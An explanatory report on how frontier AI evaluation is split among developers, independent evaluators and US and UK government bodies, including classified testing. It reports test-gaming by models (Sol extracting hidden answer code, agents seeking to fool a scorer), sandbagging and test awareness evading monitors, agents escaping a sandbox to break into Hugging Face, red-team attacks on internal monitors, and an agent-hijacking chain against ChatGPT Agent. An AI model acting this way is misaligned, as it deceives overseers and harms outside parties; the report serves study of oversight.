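# Who tests frontier AI models: dividing evaluation among developers, independent organisations and government, including classified testing

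## The steps of an evaluation and the bodies that carry them out

An AI evaluation is a planned test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards can stop it from doing. Safeguards are measures that keep a model from causing harm or helping with it, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its answers. The evaluations with the most at stake concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers, the companies that train these models, test them before and after release, as do outside organisations and government bodies. The best-known developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since June 2026, the United States has had a procedure for doing some of the testing in secret.

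Other industries settled long ago who tests what. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), compares AI with cars, where one federal agency runs crash tests, shares the data with the public and sets the safety standards. No single organisation does all three for AI.

### One test in eight steps

An evaluation requires someone to choose a threat, write the tasks, obtain the model, elicit its abilities, run the test safely, interpret the score, decide what follows and report the result. One body could do all eight steps, or several could share them. A simple cyber test illustrates what each step involves. It measures whether a model can break into a computer program through a buffer overflow, an old and common kind of flaw. The flaw occurs when a program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for an input, such as a user's name, but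 does not check the input's length. A name that is too long overwrites neighbouring memory, and an attacker who carefully chooses the excess data can gain control of the program.

The threat comes first: a harm, and a person who might cause it. Here it could be a criminal of modest skill who wants a hospital's records and cannot write the attack himself. The choice matters because a test covers only the threats that somebody thought of. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, imagine a language model that has also trained on genomic data and might spot biological threats that people miss. Nobody would have written a test for those. (Both authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, and they doubt that evaluations can bear the weight that safety policies put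 on them.)

Evaluators cannot have a model attack a real hospital, so they use substitute tasks. For example, someone writes a hundred small programs, plants one flaw in each, and adds a checker that records whether the model took the program over. A model that takes over 60 of them will probably take over about 60% of any further programs the same person writes in the same way. That estimate does not extend to hospital software that has been added to for twenty years. The model might do worse there, since real networks have defenders. It might also do much better, as Barnett and Thiergart warn, because the tasks may be too narrow or because an open setting may offer routes the evaluator never considered.

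The tasks also have to stay out of the model's training data, or the model can score well from memory. Evaluators therefore keep private test sets of questions or tasks that developers never see. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and standards, launched a programme that tests models on data it withholds from developers, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site on US federal business.

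A developer can easily obtain its own model, but outsiders often can't. Most frontier models run only on computers that the developer controls. An outsider can buy the same access as any customer, but must then send the hundred programs to those computers, where the developer could in principle read them. The customer version also has its safeguards on. If it refuses to attack the test programs, the evaluator learns about the safeguards but not about whether the model is able to carry out the attacks. To measure that ability, the evaluator wants a version without safety training, which only the developer can supply. Open-weight models are the exception. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can download and test them without asking. In 2026, the US government's testing centre assessed one such model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

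The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompts, tools, extra training or the removal of safeguards. Without enough of it, a test can badly understate what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart cite the example of CyberSecEval 2, a set of tasks from Meta, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows. When Google researchers gave the same model better tools, in a project called Naptime, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. The case also shows how far the work can be divided, since Meta wrote the tasks, Google did the elicitation and the model was OpenAI's. GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date, and Barnett and Thiergart thought later models might need less elicitation, though they called this prediction very uncertain.

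Running the test safely has become harder now that many models work as agents, using software tools over many steps without a person prompting each one. A model trying to break into a test program may also escape the machine on which the test runs. The usual precaution is a sandbox, a computer sealed off from other systems and the internet, with someone watching. Agents with a live internet connection can contact strangers. The Associated Press reports that one sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. In October 2026 NIST and two US security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. According to ExecutiveGov, the recommended steps include shutting down the unwanted behaviour, confirming containment before the agents resume work, and notifying the government.

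A score of 60 shows that the model can do at least this much, which Barnett and Thiergart call a lower bound. A score of zero would prove much less, because better tools might have raised it, or the model might have recognised the test and done badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Extra training on worked examples can bring out a hidden ability when people have such examples, as they do for known kinds of flaw, but there are none for an attack that no human has yet discovered. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that no evaluation of this type can set an upper bound on what a model can do.

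The logic seems right, but a zero still has some value. The criminal in the example can use only what he manages to get out of the model, and Barnett and Thiergart accept that a competent team can probably get more out of it than an amateur can. They are less hopeful that evaluators can match a hostile state's hackers, partly because the best information about what such hackers can do is classified. An evaluator outside government therefore does not know how good it has to be.

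Someone also has to read the record of what a model did when it passes a test. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how AI agents are tested, told the Associated Press that older methods checked only the outcome, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a huge mistake along the way. In the buffer overflow test, a model might have found the checker's answers and copied them.

A score has no effect until someone decides what follows from it. The evaluator or the developer might decide beforehand that a model which beats 50 programs needs stronger safeguards before release, or that the developer will hold it back. In their safety policies, some developers set the threshold lower, at a milder "precursor" ability, hoping for a warning before the dangerous ability appears. Barnett and Thiergart object that this order isn't guaranteed, since both abilities may appear together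 or the gap between them may be too short to act in.

The last step is the report, in which the evaluator has to balance openness against secrecy. If it publishes the hundred programs, the next model may be trained on them. If it publishes its elicitation methods, the criminal can use them too. But if it publishes only "passed", nobody outside can check the work.

### Who brings what

Developers can test a model during training, have the versions without safety training, and can decide themselves to delay a release. But they also sell the model, so a bad result costs them money, and outsiders may never learn that a developer chose not to run a test. Developers know about threats from what their users attempt and from public information, but they lack most of what intelligence agencies know.

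An independent evaluator is an organisation outside both the developer and the government that builds or runs evaluations. Some are nonprofits, such as METR in California, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete; others are businesses. An outside evaluator has less reason to judge a model favourably, and it can compare several developers' models by the same method. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted such organisations, the Associated Press notes, but the companies can limit what evaluators see or choose not to use them. An evaluator that relies on the developer's goodwill for access to the model, and perhaps for payment, is only partly independent.

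Government bodies have secret knowledge of threats, and the state has the authority to act on their test results. An intelligence agency may know which flaws foreign hackers are exploiting this month. A legislature can make a test compulsory, which a nonprofit cannot do. The main civilian testers are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a centre in the US Commerce Department now called CAISSI. The American centre, however, works largely by consent. Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and a focus on demonstrable risks such as cyber attacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre leads only unclassified evaluations of these risks, though it also works on methods and tests with the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies.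 It is disputed whether governments have enough staff and money to do this testing.

### Classification in plain words

The US government classifies information when an authorized official judges that its release would damage national security. The levels are confidential, secret and top secret, in increasing order of how severe the damage would be, and people who leak the information can go to prison. A security clearance is the government's decision, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with information up to a certain level. Even someone with a clearance may see only what their job requires. A secure facility is a room or building that the government has approved for classified material. Guards or locks control entry, visitors leave their phones outside, and the computers are not connected to the public internet.

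Classified testing is evaluation in which the test, the threshold, the setting or the result is secret by law and open only to people with a clearance. Suppose one of the hundred programs contains a real flaw that an intelligence agency has found in widely used software. Publishing the task would reveal the flaw to attackers. If the task stays classified, most of the engineers who trained the model cannot see it, and the testers have to either bring the model into the secure facility or take the task out to the model.

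### Institutions and names, 2023 to 2026

The government testing bodies are new, and their names have changed. Britain and the United States each founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The British government renamed its own the AI Security Institute in February 2025, keeping the same initials. The American institute grew out of President Biden's executive order on AI and was part of NIST. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) describes it as a testing ground of sorts for new models, with support in both parties.

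The new name in that headline was never used. On 3 June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). President Trump had already revoked Biden's order. The mission changed along with the name, and Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* describes the new emphasis on American competitiveness and threats from foreign models. Evaluating national security risks remained one of the tasks.

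On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up classified testing of models' cyber abilities (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that developers were to give the government about a month with advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The administration finalised its voluntary testing framework in August. It had still not released the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

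Two other name changes from these months could cause confusion. In May, NIST renamed its AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium, as ANSI reported in *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). The consortium is a group of member organisations and is separate from the centre. A bill text of 22 June from the House Science Committee (2026) would create a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" at NIST, which would also have the initials CAISI.

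On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence". The order almost certainly led to the centre's second renaming. The exact day of the change is uncertain, but by 12 October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The order's text, as given in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, covers agency websites and public communications but exempts historical documents. These terms would explain why NIST still lists the GLM-5.2 assessment under the name CAISI on a page with the new title.

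This time the name changed but the centre's tasks stayed essentially as they were in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The order defines super intelligence as whatever US law already counts as artificial intelligence, whereas researchers use the word for a hypothetical intellect far beyond the human. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that agencies were still mixing the two terms in early December.

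Authority over testing was shifting in the same weeks. Leaders of AI companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House on internal evaluations and outside audits. Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, with 120 days to recommend policy, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The Associated Press found that by November CAISSI had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, and that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

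Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on civil rights and technology, asked in the same story what role government testing plays if the largest companies evaluate themselves and also hire outsiders. His question raises three others about who should build the tests, who should run them and who should see the results. Building the tests takes knowledge of the models, of how to write good tasks and of secret threats, and the people with each kind of knowledge mostly work in different places. Anyone else who runs the tests depends on the developer to hand over a version without safeguards. Publishing the results can help an attacker, but keeping them secret can hide a careless test.

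## Testing by developers and by the independent evaluators they admit

The developer runs the first tests of a frontier model because nobody else has it yet. Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its tests and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an idea of how much a company can do alone. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 and rated its cyber ability "Critical", the top level in the company's safety policy.

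### What only the developer can test

Some of OpenAI's tests used material that exists only inside the company, so an outsider would struggle to write or run them. In one, Astra looked for 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken up hours or days of experienced researchers' time, and it scored 78%. In another, it attacked 22 pieces of software resembling those in OpenAI's internal systems and broke into ten, compared with one for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its staff to measure how often the model misbehaved.

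Developers can also test a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, and change or stop the training if the results are bad. Some models are never released, so outsiders see them only by invitation. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, thinks this earlier testing now matters more than testing just before release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports his argument that a smart model with bad aims would already do harm during training or in the company's own tests.

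Testing versions without safeguards matters because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how behind biological threats. OpenAI's warning mark is 80%, the score of a panel of experts. Astra scored 63% but refused many of the questions, and counting every refusal as a correct answer raised its score to 90%. Its real ability could have been on either side of the mark, and OpenAI took the cautious reading. For the most dangerous biological abilities, OpenAI also tested a "helpful-only" version, which has not learned to refuse.

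The company that runs these tests also chooses them and decides what to publish. OpenAI used four tests for the most dangerous biological abilities and found it hard to say what score should cause alarm. It set three of the thresholds partly through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra crossed none of the four. OpenAI also retired two older tests, one of them because early versions of the model had worked out from a label in the test's code how many of the candidate answers were right. Readers can compare scores with thresholds only for the tests the company chose to publish.

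Developers sometimes publish bad news about the models they sell. In the same system card, OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's and that Astra can sandbag without the monitors noticing when told to. An alarming cyber score may even help sales, since customers can take it as a sign that the model is strong. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, traces parts of today's testing to the marketing of new models. She quotes Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, who complains that many evaluations look only at performance and ignore, for instance, how often a model writes insecure software. Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients, so he has a commercial interest too. Developers' interest in sales may influence which tests they choose more than it influences the scores.

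### How far outsiders get in

Outside evaluators have, at minimum, the same access as the public. In 2025 METR, a California nonprofit, evaluated models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba without the companies' involvement, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It could do so because anyone can download the models' weights. Evaluators who have only the public interface to a closed model can test only what a customer can get out of it, and only once the model is on sale.

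Testers who get access before release can at least warn of problems before the model is out. They usually get it through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. But Axios reported in July 2026 that some testers now got days instead of weeks, and that they often shared one connection with a cap on its use. These limits make a test that finds no problems even weaker evidence of safety than usual. The developer may also change the system after the test. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards, but UK AISI could not run the tests to verify the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

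An evaluator can measure a model's ability directly using a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, a helpful-only version of Astra and another close to the release version. SecureBio asked the helpful-only version to rebuild biological AI models from published papers, and it reached 83% of the published performance, against 69% for Sol. SecureBio also tested the near-release version on its own virology questions and found that it answered 57.8% correctly, excluding refusals. OpenAI had measured about 56% on SecureBio's questions, counting refusals as wrong. Human virologists averaged 22%. The two scoring rules differ slightly, but a rough match between a developer's result and an outsider's is still useful.

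Some evaluators can also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. It may reveal that the model recognised a test or looked for a way to cheat, which the answer alone would not. Lack of access to this reasoning limits which models evaluators can compare. Apollo Research wanted to know whether Astra noticed tests more often than earlier models did, but it could see Astra's reasoning and not Sol's, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

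An outside evaluator with access to a developer's internal documents can check the developer's argument about a model rather than test the model itself. In early 2026 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work it was given. METR (2026) received the unredacted version and published a review of it. A reviewer with this access can say whether the conclusions follow from the evidence and whether the public version leaves out anything important, but the evidence still comes from the developer.

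Evaluators get the deepest access when they work in the company's offices. METR's *Updates* describes two such stays of three weeks each. In the first, reported in March 2026, a METR researcher attacked part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. In the second, reported in October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI. Both times, the evaluators found weaknesses that the companies hadn't known about. Testing the models alone would not have revealed them, because they were faults in the companies' controls.

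Developers have reason to be careful about whom they admit, since every outsider with access to an unreleased model is another possible source of leaks. In 2026, attackers stole a key to publicly available models from METR and later, in a second incident, probed its public systems, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by code name. The risk of leaks does not explain why a trusted evaluator should get three days instead of three weeks.

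### Three evaluations of OpenAI's models

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol shortly before its release. OpenAI gave METR the final model, the raw chain of thought, and a version without safeguards. It also provided a guide to its software for running agents and updated answers to a METR questionnaire about risk.

METR's main measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. When it later tested Sol, it could not give a reliable figure because Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours, beyond the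 range its tasks can measure, if it counted cheating as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

METR nonetheless concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. An important part of the independent assessment therefore depended on the developer's own data.

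METR also finds some reassurance in Sol's bad behaviour, because the model cheated and concealed things fairly openly, and OpenAI noticed and told METR. METR infers that OpenAI would probably notice worse tendencies too. It would worry more if a later model looked much better behaved, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. This argument is reasonable, but it means very few results would count as good news.

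METR did the work under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR understood that they were checking for confidential material, and it did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that drew on non-public information. METR discloses this in a footnote and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

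Apollo Research tests whether a model deceives people or sabotages its work in pursuit of its own aims. It had three days with a near-final Astra, and on two of them it could read the model's reasoning and run large numbers of tests. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But in 41% of samples, and 51% at the highest effort setting, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. Given this awareness and the short testing time, Apollo did not consider the low rates substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. To its credit, OpenAI included this caution in its system card alongside the results.

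Apollo Research's access has been uneven across developers. Its *Scheming research* lists 16 contributions to system cards between August 2024 and July 2026, of which twelve concern OpenAI, three Anthropic, one Meta and none Google. Some of its findings have been unfavourable to the developers. In May 2025 Apollo found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. Apollo also has no obligation to produce a verdict, and in February 2026 it declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

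Irregular, a commercial firm that tests what models can do in cyber attacks, ran the third evaluation. OpenAI summarises the results in the Astra card but does not say how long Irregular had for testing. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, and Sol solved 34. Astra also found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and a widely used cloud database. Irregular saw no successful attack on a target with all its usual defences in place.

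OpenAI's own specialists found more alarming capabilities in Astra than Irregular did. They gave the model web access, up to 64 helper agents and a very high reasoning setting, but none of their own ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a widely used browser that lacked some of its normal defences, and 12 hours later it had one for the official version. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Irregular tested different targets, so the two results don't contradict each other, but anyone who had only the independent figures would have underestimated Astra. OpenAI, which sells the model, probably got the more alarming result partly because it could spend more time and computing power on elicitation.

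### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share models and data. OpenAI gives its own account of the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The test, called ExploitGym, has almost 900 tasks. In each, an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack and bring back a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. The tasks include 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were unintentionally impossible. To measure the agents' full ability, OpenAI ran them without many of the safeguards it applies for customers. Most of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

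The agents were supposed to work alone and offline. Some that were stuck on impossible tasks improvised a message board to communicate with one another, and agents also got onto the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were looking mainly for information about the automatic scorer so that they could fool it. They did not need this information. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags, which OpenAI's scorer would have accepted, but they believed that it would also check their method.

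They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's security alarm didn't go off until 19 July, and the company connected the alarm to the break-in the next day.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp what this meant. OpenAI also had software that checks models' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, and estimates that running it on these tests would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Less than two weeks before the tests began, METR's report on Sol had praised OpenAI's extensive monitoring of models in internal use. That monitoring didn't cover ExploitGym, and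 METR had mostly evaluated what Sol could do.

Several organisations then divided the investigation. The security company CrowdStrike helped establish what the models had done inside both companies' networks, according to OpenAI's (2026) update of 29 July. METR investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning. It sent two staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and a contractor, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

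They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions those models had, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide what they did. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of the company's own investigation and how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the account of the missed warnings in May.

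The investigators first spent two days on site with about 285 transcripts, each a complete record of what one agent had thought and done. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. In their draft reports, the investigators pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and eventually provided about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, or search the company's systems themselves. By sampling messages and tracing each one to its author, they estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Without this check, they would have had to take OpenAI's word that the data was nearly complete.

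The material was far too long for the three investigators to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The investigators checked what they could by hand and found that Sol made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They noticed no lies, but couldn't rule them out. Whenever records are this long, independent evaluators will have the same problem of needing the developer's model to read the evidence against that model.

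OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report apart from the general terms of the work. It limited the report to thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning, while METR's private version had more than a hundred. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. In a footnote, the investigators write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders next time, and that this affected some of their judgment calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for the disclosure, which few auditors would put in writing, but the influence it describes is a concern.

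Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, praised OpenAI's cooperation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). He also took the incident as proof that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety.

However, bringing in a partner carries its own risks. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cyber test runs and found that three of its models had compromised real systems at three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the tests were joint work with Irregular and that the earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with its partner. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access. Either Anthropic or Irregular could have prevented this by checking,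 but working together made it easier for each to assume that the other had checked.

### Who pays the evaluators, and whom they know

METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It lists among its supporters the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, UK AISI and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, enough for an evaluator to afford to turn a company down.

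METR does accept free use of the companies' models, which came to about $400,000 worth in six days during the Hugging Face investigation. It can't pay salaries with this access, so the access isn't income in the usual sense, and accepting it seems better than leaving the transcripts unread. But OpenAI also controlled how fast the investigators could use the model, and their work would have been much less thorough if OpenAI had not raised the limit at their request.

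Most of the difficulty is paying salaries. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, has explained that judging the companies' safety arguments takes people who know the latest research, and that METR has to compete with those companies to hire them. Commercial evaluators can charge for their work, which helps them pay salaries and cover the high cost of hard cyber tests. But if the client is also the model's developer, the evaluator has a reason to please that developer in hopes of another contract.

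These ties became a political matter in September 2026, when the companies and the White House were discussing who should serve as outside evaluators. Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing groups were too close to the top companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former official who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An employee had also recently left Anthropic for METR. METR itself began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, and became a separate organisation in 2023.

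METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined the board after the investigation ended, and METR has said that it takes no funding from frontier labs. This means that he had no seat at OpenAI while METR was judging it and that OpenAI was not paying for the judgement, but it doesn't rule out the influence of friendship or the hope of a future job. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. An evaluator can keep someone off a case because of a marriage, but can hardly exclude everyone who might one day want to work at OpenAI.

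The other charge was closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in it regard an AI catastrophe as one of the gravest dangers. The connection is real in parts of the field. Epoch AI's *Funders* shows that this research group, which also tests models, received $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which was for years the largest funder associated with the movement. METR's donors are more mixed.

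The two charges imply opposite biases, since an evaluator with friends at OpenAI might go easy on its models and one who fears an AI catastrophe might exaggerate what they can do. METR's verdict on Sol was fairly reassuring and its report on the Hugging Face agents was not, which doesn't fit a simple story of bias. Readers also don't have to rely on guesses about motives if the evaluator publishes its method, as METR did when it gave all three time horizons for Sol.

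AI companies and safety officials respond that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models. This is true, and Barnes's account of hiring supports it. These facts explain why the ties exist, but they don't make them harmless. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs could review each other's models, which would avoid friendships between evaluators and developers. Some of the people Curi spoke to thought this unlikely because the companies compete so fiercely.

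New evaluators with no personal ties to the industry would still depend on the companies' goodwill for access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily and "you have to stay on their good side." He thinks this explains both the short testing periods and the limits on access.

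## Civilian government testing in the United States and the United Kingdom

CAISI and UK AISI also rely on voluntary agreements with developers, because neither can order a company to hand over a model. They probably get better terms than a nonprofit would, because they can offer knowledge of real attackers in return and few companies want to offend a government.

### How the American centre tests

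CAISSI is the US government's main point of contact for companies that want their AI systems tested. On 5 May 2026, when it was still called CAISI, the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements built on earlier partnerships, which the centre had renegotiated to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

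The agreements let the centre test a model before and after its public release, and the later tests can catch last-minute changes. UK AISI also tests at both stages, and said in October 2024 that tests after release give it a baseline for judging future systems.

Developers frequently give CAISI model versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which many independent evaluators struggle to get. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. This number is a poor measure of the work involved, since a quick run of multiple-choice questions and a month of attacks on a product could each count as one evaluation.

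The centre's own staff can't be experts on every threat, so it convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of specialists from several agencies. Evaluators from across government can take part in tests and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. For example, a chemical weapons specialist in another department could judge whether a model's answer would really help someone make a nerve agent, while CAISI supplies the model and the testing software. The agreements also provide for testing in classified settings.

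The agreements were a change of course for the Trump administration. It had earlier scrapped security reviews of AI as too burdensome, Cybersecurity Dive reports, and began to reconsider when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos was too good at finding software flaws to release to the public. Companies welcomed the arrangement. Natasha Crampton, who is responsible for policy on safe AI use at Microsoft, wrote that companies could not carry out tests tied to national security on their own. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, told Nextgov/FCW that CAISI was the right place for such work (*Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*).

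Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, was more cautious. He pointed out that a test of ability is only as good as its underlying idea of the threat, and he wanted CAISI to publish what it was testing for as well as the names of its partners. His objection concerns the first of the eight steps, the choice of a threat, which the announcement did not specify. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed without explanation the part of its website that described the three agreements, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

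The centre also tests foreign models. It found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged in accuracy, security and cost efficiency, Nextgov/FCW reports. The centre and UK AISI examined the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and concluded that it trailed the leading closed American models, according to UK AISI's list of publications. The two bodies have been partners since April 2024 and jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the end of that year.

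### Breaking into ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025 CAISI tested whether an outsider could take control of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer and visits websites for its user. This is a separate question from how much harm someone could do by misusing the model. Early access let CAISI's team learn how the system was built before they attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the work.

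The team found two previously unknown flaws, both ordinary software bugs. They looked harmless at first because the product's other protections seemed to stop an attacker from using them. The team then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The combined attack got past the remaining protections and worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it could have let a skilled attacker remotely control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on any website where the user had logged in.

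A 50% success rate is very high for an attacker, who can plant the same instructions on many pages and needs only some of the visiting agents to obey. The test also shows why the mix of skills on a team matters. A conventional security tester might have dismissed the two flaws as useless, and a specialist in language models might never have looked for them. The account comes from OpenAI, whose product CAISI broke into. OpenAI presents it as an example of governments and industry making products safer together, but it is unflattering enough to the company to be credible.

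### How UK AISI measures cyber ability

UK AISI is a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has published far more about its methods than the American centre, especially on cyber attacks.

Some of the institute's cyber tests resemble the hundred small programs with planted flaws. It has 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, covering skills such as breaking weak encryption, attacking websites and working out what a program does without its source code. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the average pass rates on the expert-level tasks in spring 2026: 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 52.4% for the older GPT-5.4.

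A real intrusion needs many such skills in the right order. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. If it had only one try at each step, it would complete the whole attack 19% of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself 32 times). In practice a model can go back and try again, so its success also depends on whether it notices its mistakes, which pass rates on separate tasks don't measure.

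The institute therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of computers and services that a model must attack from beginning to end. One, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network and takes 32 steps. Another, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system and takes seven. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April 2026, and GPT-5.5 then completed it in two of ten attempts. In later testing, Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones six times out of ten and Cooling Tower three times out of ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

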